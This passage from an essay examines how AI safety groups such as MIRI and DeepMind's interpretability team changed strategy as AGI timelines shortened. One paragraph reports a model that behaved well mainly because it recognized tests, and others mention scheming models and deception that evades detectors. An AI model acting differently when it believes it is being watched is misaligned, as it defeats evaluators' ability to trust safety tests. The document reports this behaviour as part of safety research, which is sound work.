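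A more basic limit is that citations don't measure risk reduction. A safety paper can collect hundreds of citations without changing how any company trains its models, and a test that one company adopts may matter a lot even if few people cite it. The patent results help a little, since investors and inventors care about use. But they measure commercial use, and nobody has measured the penalty for work meant to prevent a disaster. The direction of the effect should carry over, as should the finding that large moves reduce impact by roughly a factor of two or three, though the exact figures probably don't.

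### How much money it takes to move a scientist

A group might hope to offset the cost of retraining with more funding. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. Staff told Myers that they often use these calls to fill gaps, meaning areas of science where the agency has no active grants. The calls varied in how much money they offered and how close they were to each scientist's earlier publications, so Myers could compare how strongly money and closeness influenced the decision to apply.

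Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but a scientist's closeness to the call mattered far more. The average scientist applied to about one call in 1,800. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

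Myers found that a scientist would be indifferent between a project of average closeness to their past work and one that is one standard deviation closer only if the average project offered about four times as much expected grant funding. The standard deviation here measures how widely scientists' choices vary. The paper's appendix shows how short this step is with the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The closer project is a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and the average one is a DNA vaccine for monkeys against a relative of HIV. Most people would call these the same line of work, but the scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept the HIV-related project over the dengue trial.

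This figure combines several kinds of cost. Single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and scientists who change subjects also have to acquire new knowledge. The estimate also includes some scientists' preference for their current subject. It comes from people who were free to ignore the call and apply for an ordinary grant, so it measures what they would demand before moving, not how much worse their work would be afterwards. An institute's director can ask staff to change projects without quadrupling their budgets. The equipment part of the cost should also be smaller for AI safety researchers, who need fewer specialized machines and can use rented chips for different experiments.

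Myers found that targeted grants could still be good value, because they may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output would more than offset the extra cost. In the appendix, winning a targeted grant raised the average standing of the journals in which a scientist later published by about 16%, compared with 8% for an ordinary grant, though this difference could be due to chance. It disappeared after adjustments for the applicants, their projects and the competitions they entered, as one would expect if the advantage came from who applied. For a safety funder, this suggests that an attractive call for work on a neglected topic will mostly bring in good researchers from related areas, and is less likely to get specialists in distant fields to switch.

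### An interpretability team that changed course

The best-documented case in AI safety is Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks to determine what they compute. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had turned to whatever work seemed most useful in preparing for AGI, and that it would judge its work by results on practical tasks.

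One reason was disappointment that, in the team's view, it and others had made too little progress toward complete understanding, and that most existing techniques struggled with the large models and long chains of reasoning that now matter. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. When a researcher disables one part, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to learn what the disabled part did. The models had also become more interesting to study. They now showed signs of scheming and of recognizing tests, and researchers had learned to train a hidden goal into a model to check whether a method found it.

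The team also changed course partly because of timelines. It thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to make work useful in that window particularly valuable. But it also argued that research with quick feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is twenty years away, and that either argument alone justified some of its approach. The team would probably have changed course under longer timelines too, so the case shows that specialists can leave a research program but is weaker evidence that a forecast can make them leave.

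The team's account of sparse autoencoders is the clearest example of a specialized tool losing value. A neural network produces a long list of numbers at each step. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for one concept a person can understand. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and scored them by how accurately they reproduced the original numbers while using few items. The scores improved, but no version reproduced the numbers perfectly, and it was unclear how much error was acceptable.

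Practical tasks were much more informative. The team had predicted that a simple classifier built on the dictionary's items would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. It also got poor results when it tried to make models forget things. The tools did work well for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. The team cut back because the tools did not seem useful enough to justify the resources the field was putting into them, though it did not conclude that they were useless. This is the right comparison to make, and sunk costs tend to prevent it.

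The Google DeepMind team's main claim about retraining is that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to other safety problems. Its leading example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become good at noticing tests. Anthropic interpretability researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to noticing a test and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The measured rate rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team argues that, even though the goal was an application, not an explanation, interpretability researchers were the right people for this job because they know how to work with a model's internals.

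In this example, the method that worked best was a single steering pattern derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. If such a simple method is enough, much of the specialists' expertise was not needed, and a capable engineer from another field might have done as well. The team would answer that knowing which simple method to try is itself a skill. Both could be true, and one success is not enough to show how much each explains. The team also has an interest in believing that its skills are widely useful.

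The penalty described in the economics of science should be small for a move of this kind. The researchers still study the insides of language models, often with the same software. A measure based on cited journals would show little change if their new papers cite the same machine-learning conferences. The team also advises others to pick problems that suit their existing skills. This advice helps limit retraining, but it may lead researchers to choose a useful problem over a more important one that requires new skills.

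### The case against the move

A defender of full reverse-engineering can accept most of this history and still reject the conclusion. The team singles out six months of inconclusive work on a new tool, which is a short trial for basic science. It concedes that more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment, calls them one bet among several, and does not want all such work to stop. It thinks the next researcher to join the field will do more good on practical tasks. That is a judgment, made in late 2025, about how to divide researchers between the two kinds of work, and the evidence on sparse autoencoders bears on only one way to reach full understanding.

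Practical tasks may also be poor tests of the situation that matters most. The team itself warns of this, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly reason that they should lie. Such a detector would score perfectly on an easy test but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team proposes to keep checking whether the task still tracks the real goal. This will not reassure someone who believes that only near-complete understanding could expose a model that hides its aims, since today's models can't be used to test what a much more capable one would hide. Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that work on present models will work on later ones, and a success such as the one with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence that they will, for at least one generation.

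The pivot penalty is another reason for caution, though more for the field than for the team. If researchers who leave a subject lose their edge in it, the field cannot easily send them back when the old approach starts to look promising. Hill and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the pandemic, which would have been worse if nobody had already developed the relevant expertise, and they recommend supporting a varied set of scientists. One team can therefore be right to leave reverse-engineering even if it would be a mistake for every team to leave. The first teams to leave also give up less than the last, because the last take the remaining expertise with them.

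### From research to policy advocacy

Some groups that shorten their timelines conclude that technical work will not be ready and that governments have to act first. MIRI drew roughly this conclusion when it turned from theoretical research to policy and public communication. That change is much larger for a researcher than the move at Google DeepMind. A policy report that cites law reviews and government documents, and nothing its author has cited before, has a pivot of 1, the maximum.

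Little of a researcher's expertise applies directly to advocacy. Tracing software is of no use in a legislator's office, and old coauthors seldom know the staff who draft bills. An advocate's judgment consists of knowing which committee matters, when the time is right for a proposal and why a similar bill failed last time. The high-pivot papers suggest that a researcher who becomes an advocate is likely to come up with original proposals but lack the ordinary background needed to tell which are workable. Technical knowledge and the standing to explain it do carry over.

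The evidence on papers and patents doesn't measure advocacy, so the comparison could mislead in either direction. Academic success depends on competing with specialists, but a new policy area may have few of them. One good law could also be worth more than many papers, so a mediocre advocate might still do more good than an excellent theorist. Suppose the institute's whole staff turned to policy, and experienced advocates could produce V with the same money. The old program is now worth 0.30V. Staying would have been better if the converted researchers were a quarter as effective as experienced advocates, since they would produce 0.25V, but switching would have been better if they were a third as effective, since they would produce 0.33V. Nobody knows which is closer, and spending two of four years learning would favor staying.

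The institute could also hire people who already know policy. Its researchers would then need less retraining, because they could test released models and explain the results to officials their new colleagues know.

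## Staff identity and recruitment

A group of theorists may never think of hiring policy staff. Suppose the invented institute's ten researchers meet to decide what to do about a four-year timeline. They list a faster version of the present program, a smaller version, and two other ways of studying networks' internal workings, then compare the four carefully and choose the best. Testing released models might be worth more than any of the four, but nobody suggests it because nobody thinks of the institute as a place that does testing. This is a different problem from sunk costs, which distort how people compare the options they do consider.

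Stuart Albert and David Whetten's *Organizational Identity* (1985), the standard account of how members understand their organization, defines an organization's identity as what its members consider central, distinctive and lasting about it. Albert and Whetten had worked at a university where a modest budget cut caused more alarm than its size seemed to warrant, and their chapter considers whether a university is more like a church or a business. They argued that members rarely discuss such questions until easier ways of settling a disagreement have failed.

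A group's identity can rule out options without anyone noticing. An institute's staff might describe themselves as the people who can read a network's goals from the inside. If someone proposes anything else, colleagues say it isn't really what the institute does, and the conversation moves on before anyone has estimated the proposal's value. Some of this filtering is useful, since ten people can't weigh every possible use of their time, and a shared purpose spares them from considering hundreds of bad ideas. It becomes a problem when people adopted the identity under one forecast and keep using it to exclude options after the forecast has changed.

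### The digital photography company

Mary Tripsas (2009) traced the process through a change of technology in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*. The company, which Tripsas calls Linco, sold memory cards for digital cameras, and its staff and customers thought of it as a photography business. USB flash drives used the same kind of memory, so Linco had most of what it needed to make them, but they weren't photography products. People at Linco noticed and interpreted market developments by what would matter to a photography company, and were slow to see the drives as an opportunity.

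Linco did eventually sell flash drives, and its identity changed afterward. For a time employees were unsure what kind of company they worked for. Managers then tried to redefine it as a memory company, which was hard because its routines and outsiders' expectations had grown up around photography.

This is a single case, and a company can miss a product for more ordinary reasons, such as doubt about whether it will sell. Still, Linco started selling a product that did not fit its identity, and only afterwards had to revise its account of itself. A safety group would find this harder, because a company soon has sales figures for an unusual product, while a group may wait years to learn whether an unusual project reduced any risk.

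### The recruitment loop

An organization tends to keep its identity because new staff usually share its views. Benjamin Schneider's *The People Make the Place* (1987) explains why. People apply to organizations whose aims they share (attraction), organizations hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Over time the staff become more alike without anyone changing their mind.

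Differences in who applies, who is hired and who stays can leave an institute with a staff that mostly believes in its approach, even if most of the field doubts it. Suppose that one in five qualified researchers believes in the approach, a ratio of 1 to 4. If believers are ten times as likely to apply, the applicants are 10 to 4 in favor. If the institute is twice as likely to hire a believer as a doubter, its new staff are 5 to 1 in favor. If 90% of believers and 60% of doubters are still there after three years, the ratio is 7.5 to 1. About seven in eight of the remaining staff then believe in the approach, and they will decide what a new forecast means for the program.

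Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) tested part of this idea in *Personality and Organizations*, using data on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations, and found that managers in the same organization had more similar personalities than chance would produce. That fits the theory, but personality is not the same as belief in a research plan, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI safety groups. I expect it to be stronger there because the field is small and applicants can read a group's arguments before they apply.

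A group also has good reasons to hire believers. People work harder on a plan they think will succeed, and a team of ten can't reopen its basic assumptions every month. The believers may also be right, since the people who know an approach best sometimes see its promise when others don't. But an outsider can learn very little from the staff's agreement, because they would agree whether or not the plan was sound.

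### MIRI from 2000 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best case for testing these ideas because it has changed its main line of work five times and published its reasons for most of the changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, it aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky then studied how to make such an AI safe and decided the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

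No later change was as large as that reversal. From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built communities. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute organized an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and moved to agent foundations, which is mathematical research on systems that reason about a larger world they are part of.

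Timelines first became a factor in 2017, when MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. This was partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without a major conceptual breakthrough. Senior staff still put a medium-to-high probability on no AGI by 2035. MIRI concluded that some lines of research would no longer produce results in time, and that AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning of 2017.

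The second lesson seems to favor studying machine learning systems, and MIRI had begun an agenda on them the year before. The program that became its main focus took almost the opposite approach. Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI, wrote in *2018 Update* that the program aimed to find entirely new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, so improving such systems would not help much. Given that belief, the program was a reasonable long shot. It was also what one would expect from people MIRI had hired to do foundational theory, and Soares called it "quite contiguous" with the earlier work.

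The same post describes the recruitment loop more directly than organizations usually do. MIRI had required an "extremely close fit" between new hires' research taste and its own, and although it could now relax this somewhat, it still wanted a fairly close fit. Soares told readers that if the earlier results didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either, a message that serves as both attraction and selection. MIRI had also decided to keep its research private by default, for fear of speeding up AGI. Whatever the merits of that policy, it meant that only people who had passed this hiring filter could see the evidence of whether the program was working. In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

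Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the reason was that the work was going too slowly given how near AGI might be, so it was better to give up and try something else.

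Soares and Yudkowsky supplied some of the program's founding ideas and surrounded themselves with people who shared their taste, yet they ended it within four years, in the year spending peaked, and announced the failure publicly. This counts against a strong version of the recruitment loop. Staff selected for shared taste may be slow to doubt a plan, but they can still notice that it isn't producing anything.

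### Three years without a main strategy

MIRI announced its next strategy in January 2024, three years after the admission, having begun the change during 2023. In the meantime, it looked for better plans, supported its older research on a smaller scale, held written debates with other alignment researchers and published its general views. MIRI spent at least $5.4 million each year from 2021 through 2023, or at least $16 million in total, though this also paid for continuing research and the first year of public outreach.

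The December 2020 post listed three possible futures for MIRI: housing a more varied set of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying its old insights forward in another form. All three were technical research, and the post described the next directions as unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. The list did not include policy and public communication, which later became the strategy.

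This looks like an effect of the filter. In the 2018 post, Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, had described MIRI as a group that mostly left politics and outreach to others. GovAI and other groups were already working on AI policy, so MIRI could have noticed the option. But MIRI says it had considered an international halt and thought the obstacles so obvious that a technical solution seemed likelier, despite how little progress anyone had made. That was a defensible judgment before ChatGPT, and an outsider can't tell from the published record whether people rejected the option on its merits or never took it seriously. Minutes of the 2021 and 2022 strategy meetings would help, if anyone kept them.

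MIRI attributes the eventual change to lost hope in technical work and an unexpectedly receptive public. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Leading researchers and the heads of AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

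Shorter timelines matter less in this account. MIRI says it already had short timelines, and that GPT-4 made some of its staff even more pessimistic. In a fall 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated the time until AGI, with a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. One person's answer of 52 years explains much of the gap. If ten people answered, the other nine would have averaged about 10.4 years. The median implies AGI in 2032, which is somewhat earlier than the 2017 update suggested but not a large change over six years.

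Timelines still matter to the explanation because MIRI lost hope of finding a technical solution *in time*. A research program that needs thirty years is promising if sixty years remain, but hopeless if only nine do. MIRI's researchers had believed for years that the deadline was close, but they changed their estimate of how fast they could work and their view of what else might succeed. A group can therefore hold short timelines for a long time without acting on them, until an alternative looks possible.

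### Who stayed, who left and who joined

Researcher Lisa Thiergart disagreed with MIRI's new strategy in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart accepted a short-term push on communication and policy but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage over the medium and long term. Thiergart wanted more empirical staff and more technical work to support regulation, aimed at scientific advisers and decision makers in AI companies, and doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years.

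Thiergart stayed, although the loop implies that such a person leaves or goes quiet. Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that Thiergart was managing the research program and was half of a new two-person team on technical AI governance. The team would look for weaknesses in proposals such as responsible scaling policies, answer governments' requests for comment and advise policymakers. This work is close to part of the request in the footnote, so the dissent seems to have affected the strategy, though MIRI did not accept the request to make research a main priority.

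A reader of MIRI's announcement had wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could move to policy and outreach. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) said that its whole agent foundations team would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that agent foundations work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Managers had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it operate as an independent group legally under MIRI with its own restricted funding, and decided against both.

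Abram Demski, who joined MIRI in 2017, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that the decision process had taken up much of the year's research time, followed by grant applications and a job search that had not yet produced any funding. A reader of MIRI's newsletter on LessWrong objected that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, so a group that wants one should want somebody to be working on the problems it would leave time for. MIRI could answer that others can fund this research, and that few people are making the public case for a halt. But if each group reasons this way, there may be no agent foundations researchers left when the pause begins.

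MIRI therefore changed its work largely by changing its staff. At least one alignment researcher, Peter Barnett, moved to the governance team, and Soares and Yudkowsky became full-time advocates, but most of the new capacity came from hiring. The pivot penalty suggests this was sensible, since specialists in decision theory would have been beginners at policy work in Washington. The change was also slow. A member of the communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the work of making the shift was a large part of why MIRI looked quieter in 2024. The first major product of the new strategy, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025, four years and nine months after MIRI admitted failure. That is more than half of the nine years that the median researcher in 2023 expected to have left.

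### Money and output to 2026

Earlier donations allowed MIRI to change direction slowly. It received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, in 2020 and more major support the next year. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Most groups whose main program had failed would have had to persuade donors to fund a new one within months. The reserves gave MIRI time to search for a new program, but they also removed pressure that might have shortened the search.

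| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2017 | $2.1 to 2.5 million (planned) | Start of the engineering-heavy program |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Program judged to have largely failed |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new strategy |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Book and draft treaty |
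| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | Outreach and governance |

By late 2025 the institute had shifted mainly to communications and governance. MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team. Only a small amount of technical alignment research remained in-house. The book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. For 2026, MIRI planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which by then was mostly governance work.

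MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for other work. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI estimated in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money and 195 new donors gave the rest. Early in 2026, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together, these gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

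MIRI has continued to produce new work. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for news and analysis and reported six new papers from the governance team, along with interviews and television appearances. It is much harder to tell whether any of this has made a halt more likely. By late 2025, MIRI reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but that it remained to be seen how much this would lead to action.

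### Keeping the identity small

Bourgon's strategy update adopts the motto "keep your identity small", which is meant to prevent the problem that Albert and Whetten's theory describes. The update describes MIRI as a place for people who care about humanity's future and share "a loose set of intuitions" about the difficulty of building smarter-than-human AI safely. It says they should drop any stereotypical MIRI belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

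MIRI's record with strategies supports the rule. It has abandoned its efforts to speed up AI, its community building, its 2017 program and finally most of its alignment research, under leaders who had championed much of what they dropped. Its descriptions of itself have changed more slowly, as Linco's did. In a written statement for the Senate forum in November 2023, well into the pivot, Malo Bourgon (2023) still called MIRI a research nonprofit that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. After the agent foundations team left, the reader who questioned the decision also asked whether it was time for MIRI to change its name again.

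The strategies the rule protects may be less important than the intuitions it leaves in place. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a critic quoted Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which she argues that they reached the same conclusions about today's neural networks as Yudkowsky had about the hand-coded systems of 2008. A MIRI employee replied that the type of system had never been crucial to the argument, because any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks make matters worse because nobody designs their inner workings. If the employee is right, the conclusions stayed the same because the argument never depended on the technology, but if Collier is right, they are the kind of belief that a selected staff would fail to question. The constancy of MIRI's views is consistent with both explanations, so the technical argument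 has to be judged directly.

The recruitment loop can also mislead a group into giving up too early. Another reader of the strategy update pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar basic assumptions. Their failure is weaker evidence that the problem is intractable than the same number of independent failures would be. MIRI had chosen its researchers for a close match in taste, so their disappointing results were especially likely to share a cause. MIRI treated those results as a reason to doubt the whole field's prospects as well as its own, although it also cited slow progress elsewhere in the field.

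Since then, the loop has started again with a different set of beliefs. In a hiring notice for its 2026 communications team, MIRI first sought people in its existing network, and their friends, to work on "getting the MIRI worldview in front of as many eyes as possible." Someone who thinks alignment may be solved in time is unlikely to apply. That helps if the worldview is correct, because a campaign needs people who mean what they say. But if technical work started to go much better than MIRI expects, the people best placed to notice would mostly be the researchers who left in 2024.

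## Mission statements, legal form and promises to users

The invented institute has also made commitments that outsiders can hold it to. Its mission statement promises a method for identifying a neural network's goals from its internal workings, and its founding documents describe its purpose in similar terms. Forty research groups use its software and expect updates. The institute would have to rewrite its mission, perhaps ask a regulator for permission, and disappoint people who had relied on it in good faith if it switched to testing released models. This would be difficult even if the director were unbiased and the staff held varied opinions.

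### Why reliable organizations are hard to change

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained this difficulty in 1984 with structural inertia theory. They began with two things people want from an organization. One is reliability, meaning that it delivers what it promised, on time and at the promised quality. The other is accountability, meaning that it can document how it used its resources and which rules and decisions led to a result. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, illustrate reliability with Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle service. In June 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for one passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight, and the publicity more than repaid the loss.

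Accountability matters most when a service is risky or its results are hard to judge. A foundation usually can't tell whether a safety group has reduced the risk from AI, so it checks whether the group did the work it proposed.

To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to do much the same thing next year as this year. It writes down its goals and standardizes its routines, and its members gain an interest in keeping both. Clients, investors and recruits prefer such organizations, so those that resist change tend to survive. Inertia is therefore a side effect of reliability and accountability, and it can arise without anyone making a mistake.

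Hannan and Freeman thought inertia was strongest in four core features: an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology (including members' skills) and marketing strategy, meaning the kinds of clients it serves and how it attracts resources. For the institute, these are the promise to read networks' goals, the director's accountability to the board, the tracing tools and the knowledge of how to use them, and the AI companies and foundations it hopes to please. Switching to testing would change at least the institute's stated goals and core technology. Merging with a similar institute would be a peripheral change.

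Changing a core feature should raise the risk that the organization fails, because the change temporarily interrupts reliable work and weakens people's reasons for supporting the organization. Peripheral changes should do little harm. Hannan and Freeman also defined inertia as high when an organization reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. A group that takes two years to change its strategy could be quick enough in a field with fifteen-year timelines but inert in one with four-year timelines.

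### Whether change makes organizations fail

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on 136 American airlines between 1962 and 1985. The airlines' environment changed abruptly in October 1978, when the government gave up control over fares and entry to the industry. Kelly and Amburgey counted it as a strategic change when an airline went from carrying one kind of load (passengers, mail, parcels or heavy freight) to several, or the reverse, and when it bought into other lines of business or sold them off. Sixty-two of the airlines closed or became part of another company. None of the four kinds of change had a detectable effect on that risk, and two of the four estimates leaned toward fewer failures.

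This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. The airlines made only 89 such changes, and only 10 of the rarest kind, so the study could have missed a sizable effect. Adding freight to a passenger service is also a milder change than dropping a research program. Kelly and Amburgey noted that they had not tested changes in goals, authority or technology.

Their other results are more useful to a safety group. Deregulation did not prompt airlines to change strategy. They became less likely to buy or sell other businesses and no more likely to change what they carried, though Kelly and Amburgey thought this might be because flying now offered better opportunities. Airlines that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again, which Kelly and Amburgey called momentum. If this carries over to safety groups, MIRI is more likely to change direction again because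 it has already done so five times. But some airlines may have been more inclined to change from the start, which would produce the same pattern.

Earlier tests of whether organizational change raises the risk of failure gave mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey summarize a study of voluntary organizations in Toronto, which are the closest to AI safety groups of those tested. Organizations that changed their service area or sponsorship were more likely to fail, but those that changed their goals or structure were not. Those that replaced their chief executive were less likely to fail. Among California savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five did not.

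A much larger study, *Resetting The Clock* (1993), supports the theory. It covered 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years and found that changes immediately raised the risk of failure. The title refers to the idea that a major change makes an established organization as precarious as a new one.

In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll wrote that the research generally supports the theory's basic insights. Hannan had an interest in that conclusion, but the three also conceded that limiting the theory to four core features was unfounded, since researchers had been calling almost anything a core feature. In their revised version, the importance of a change depends on how many other changes it sets off. When a unit changes its rules, it puts other units in breach of them, and those units must adjust, which may affect still more units. A unit misses opportunities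 while it reorganizes, so the damage is greater when an organization's parts depend on each other more tightly and respond more slowly.

They measure the reorganization by the total time that all units spend on it and by the time from the first change to the last. If the institute's pivot forces its research, hiring, fundraising and software teams to reorganize for three months each, the total is twelve team-months whether they go one after another or all at once. But the first way takes a year and the second takes three months. With four-year timelines, that nine-month difference is almost a fifth of the remaining time.

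Organization researchers take the theory of structural inertia for granted but seldom develop it, according to Schwarz, Yang and colleagues (2018) in *A classification of structural inertia*. They studied 755 companies on the Taiwanese stock exchange from 2000 to 2011, using financial distress as the sign of failure. The risk to inert firms varied with the type of inertia, sudden shocks in their surroundings and their spare resources. Spare resources probably matter to safety groups too, since MIRI's reserves carried it through three years without a main strategy.

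Changing core strategy probably does raise the risk of closure for a while, but the effect varies too much between studies to predict its size for any one group. Structural inertia theory deals with the survival of organizations, which for a safety group is only a means, so the risk has to be weighed against the work the group would produce. With the lower estimate of the pivot penalty, the institute's staff would produce about 0.38V by testing released models, against 0.30V from the old program. If the institute has a 10% chance of closing when it stays on course, and a closed institute produces nothing, staying is worth 0.27V. Switching is worth more unless it raises the chance of closure above about 29%. The actual threshold is higher, because the staff and donors of a closed institute can take their skills and money elsewhere.

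### Missions that name a method

The institute's mission rules out testing released models because it names a method. If the mission were to reduce the chance that people lose control of advanced AI, the institute could make the same pivot without changing its mission. But with a narrow mission, funders know what they are paying for, applicants know what they would be doing, and everyone can see when the method has failed. A narrow mission also gives people grounds to object to a bad pivot, which a mission broad enough to permit any pivot does not.

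The classic case of a charity outliving its mission is the American organization now called the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It collected small gifts through a national network of local chapters and paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be safe and effective in 1955. The foundation's mission named an outcome so specific that achieving it would leave the foundation needing a new one. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills expected the foundation to survive by finding new goals, partly because its volunteers had come to value it for more than its fight against polio. It turned to birth defects in 1958 and later took up premature birth.

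The March of Dimes changed its stated goal but kept its leader, chapters and way of raising money, a partial change in Hannan and Freeman's terms. Its survival is little evidence of whether birth defects were the best use of donors' next dollar. Such an organization is likely to look for a cause that suits its existing structure, much as a safety group may look for a new purpose for its existing program. The March of Dimes could instead have closed and let its volunteers and donors choose among other charities.

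A safety group that now expects shorter AI timelines has a different problem, because the outcome it seeks has become more urgent but its method no longer has time to work. If its mission statement names the outcome, the mission should not stop the group from changing methods.

### What the law allows

Legal limits are a smaller obstacle to changing direction than many staff expect, except for groups that turn to lobbying. An American charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can move from one kind of research to another fairly freely. It has to report significant changes in its programs on its annual return to the Internal Revenue Service, and if its founding documents name the old purpose, it has to amend them under state law. Money that donors gave for a particular purpose stays restricted to that purpose.

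The same charity may lobby, meaning that it may try to influence legislation, but only up to a limit. By default, lobbying must be no "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase the law leaves vague. Most public charities can choose a clearer test by filing a short form. The ceiling then depends on what the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year:

| Annual spending | Share it may use for lobbying |
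|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5%, up to a total of $1 million |

A charity may spend at most a quarter of its allowance on grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to contact legislators about a particular bill. The institute spends $1.5 million a year, so it could spend up to $225,000 a year on lobbying, including up to $56,250 on grassroots lobbying. The allowance stops growing once a charity's annual spending reaches $17 million. A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that regularly spends more than 150% of its allowance over four years loses its tax exemption. No 501(c)(3) charity may support or oppose a candidate for office.

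These limits restrict charities less than they seem to, because much advocacy isn't legally lobbying. A charity may publish balanced analysis, advise agencies on regulations or answer a committee's written request for testimony without using its lobbying allowance. A book that calls for a halt to AI development does not count as grassroots lobbying if it names no bill. A group that wants to spend most of its money on passing a law can set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby without a cap, but donors to the sister organization cannot deduct their gifts.

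England and Wales do not cap how much charities spend on campaigning. A charity may campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purposes, but political activity can't become its reason for existing. A body whose purpose is to change the law cannot be a charity, so a group that exists only to win a ban on superintelligence would have to take another legal form.

Changing a charity's purposes takes longer in England and Wales than in the United States. A charity set up as a company needs the votes of 75% of its voting members and the prior consent of the Charity Commission, the regulator. The Commission considers the charity's original purposes, how close the new ones are to them, and whether the new ones suit present circumstances. An institute whose purpose is to advance education and research in computer science could switch to testing without the Commission's consent, while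 one whose purpose is to advance interpretability research might have to apply. Drafting the purposes broadly at the start takes almost no extra work.

### How 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus

Users' expectations can bind an organization even when its mission is broad, as with 80,000 Hours. It helps people choose careers that do the most good, and for years it covered many causes, including pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

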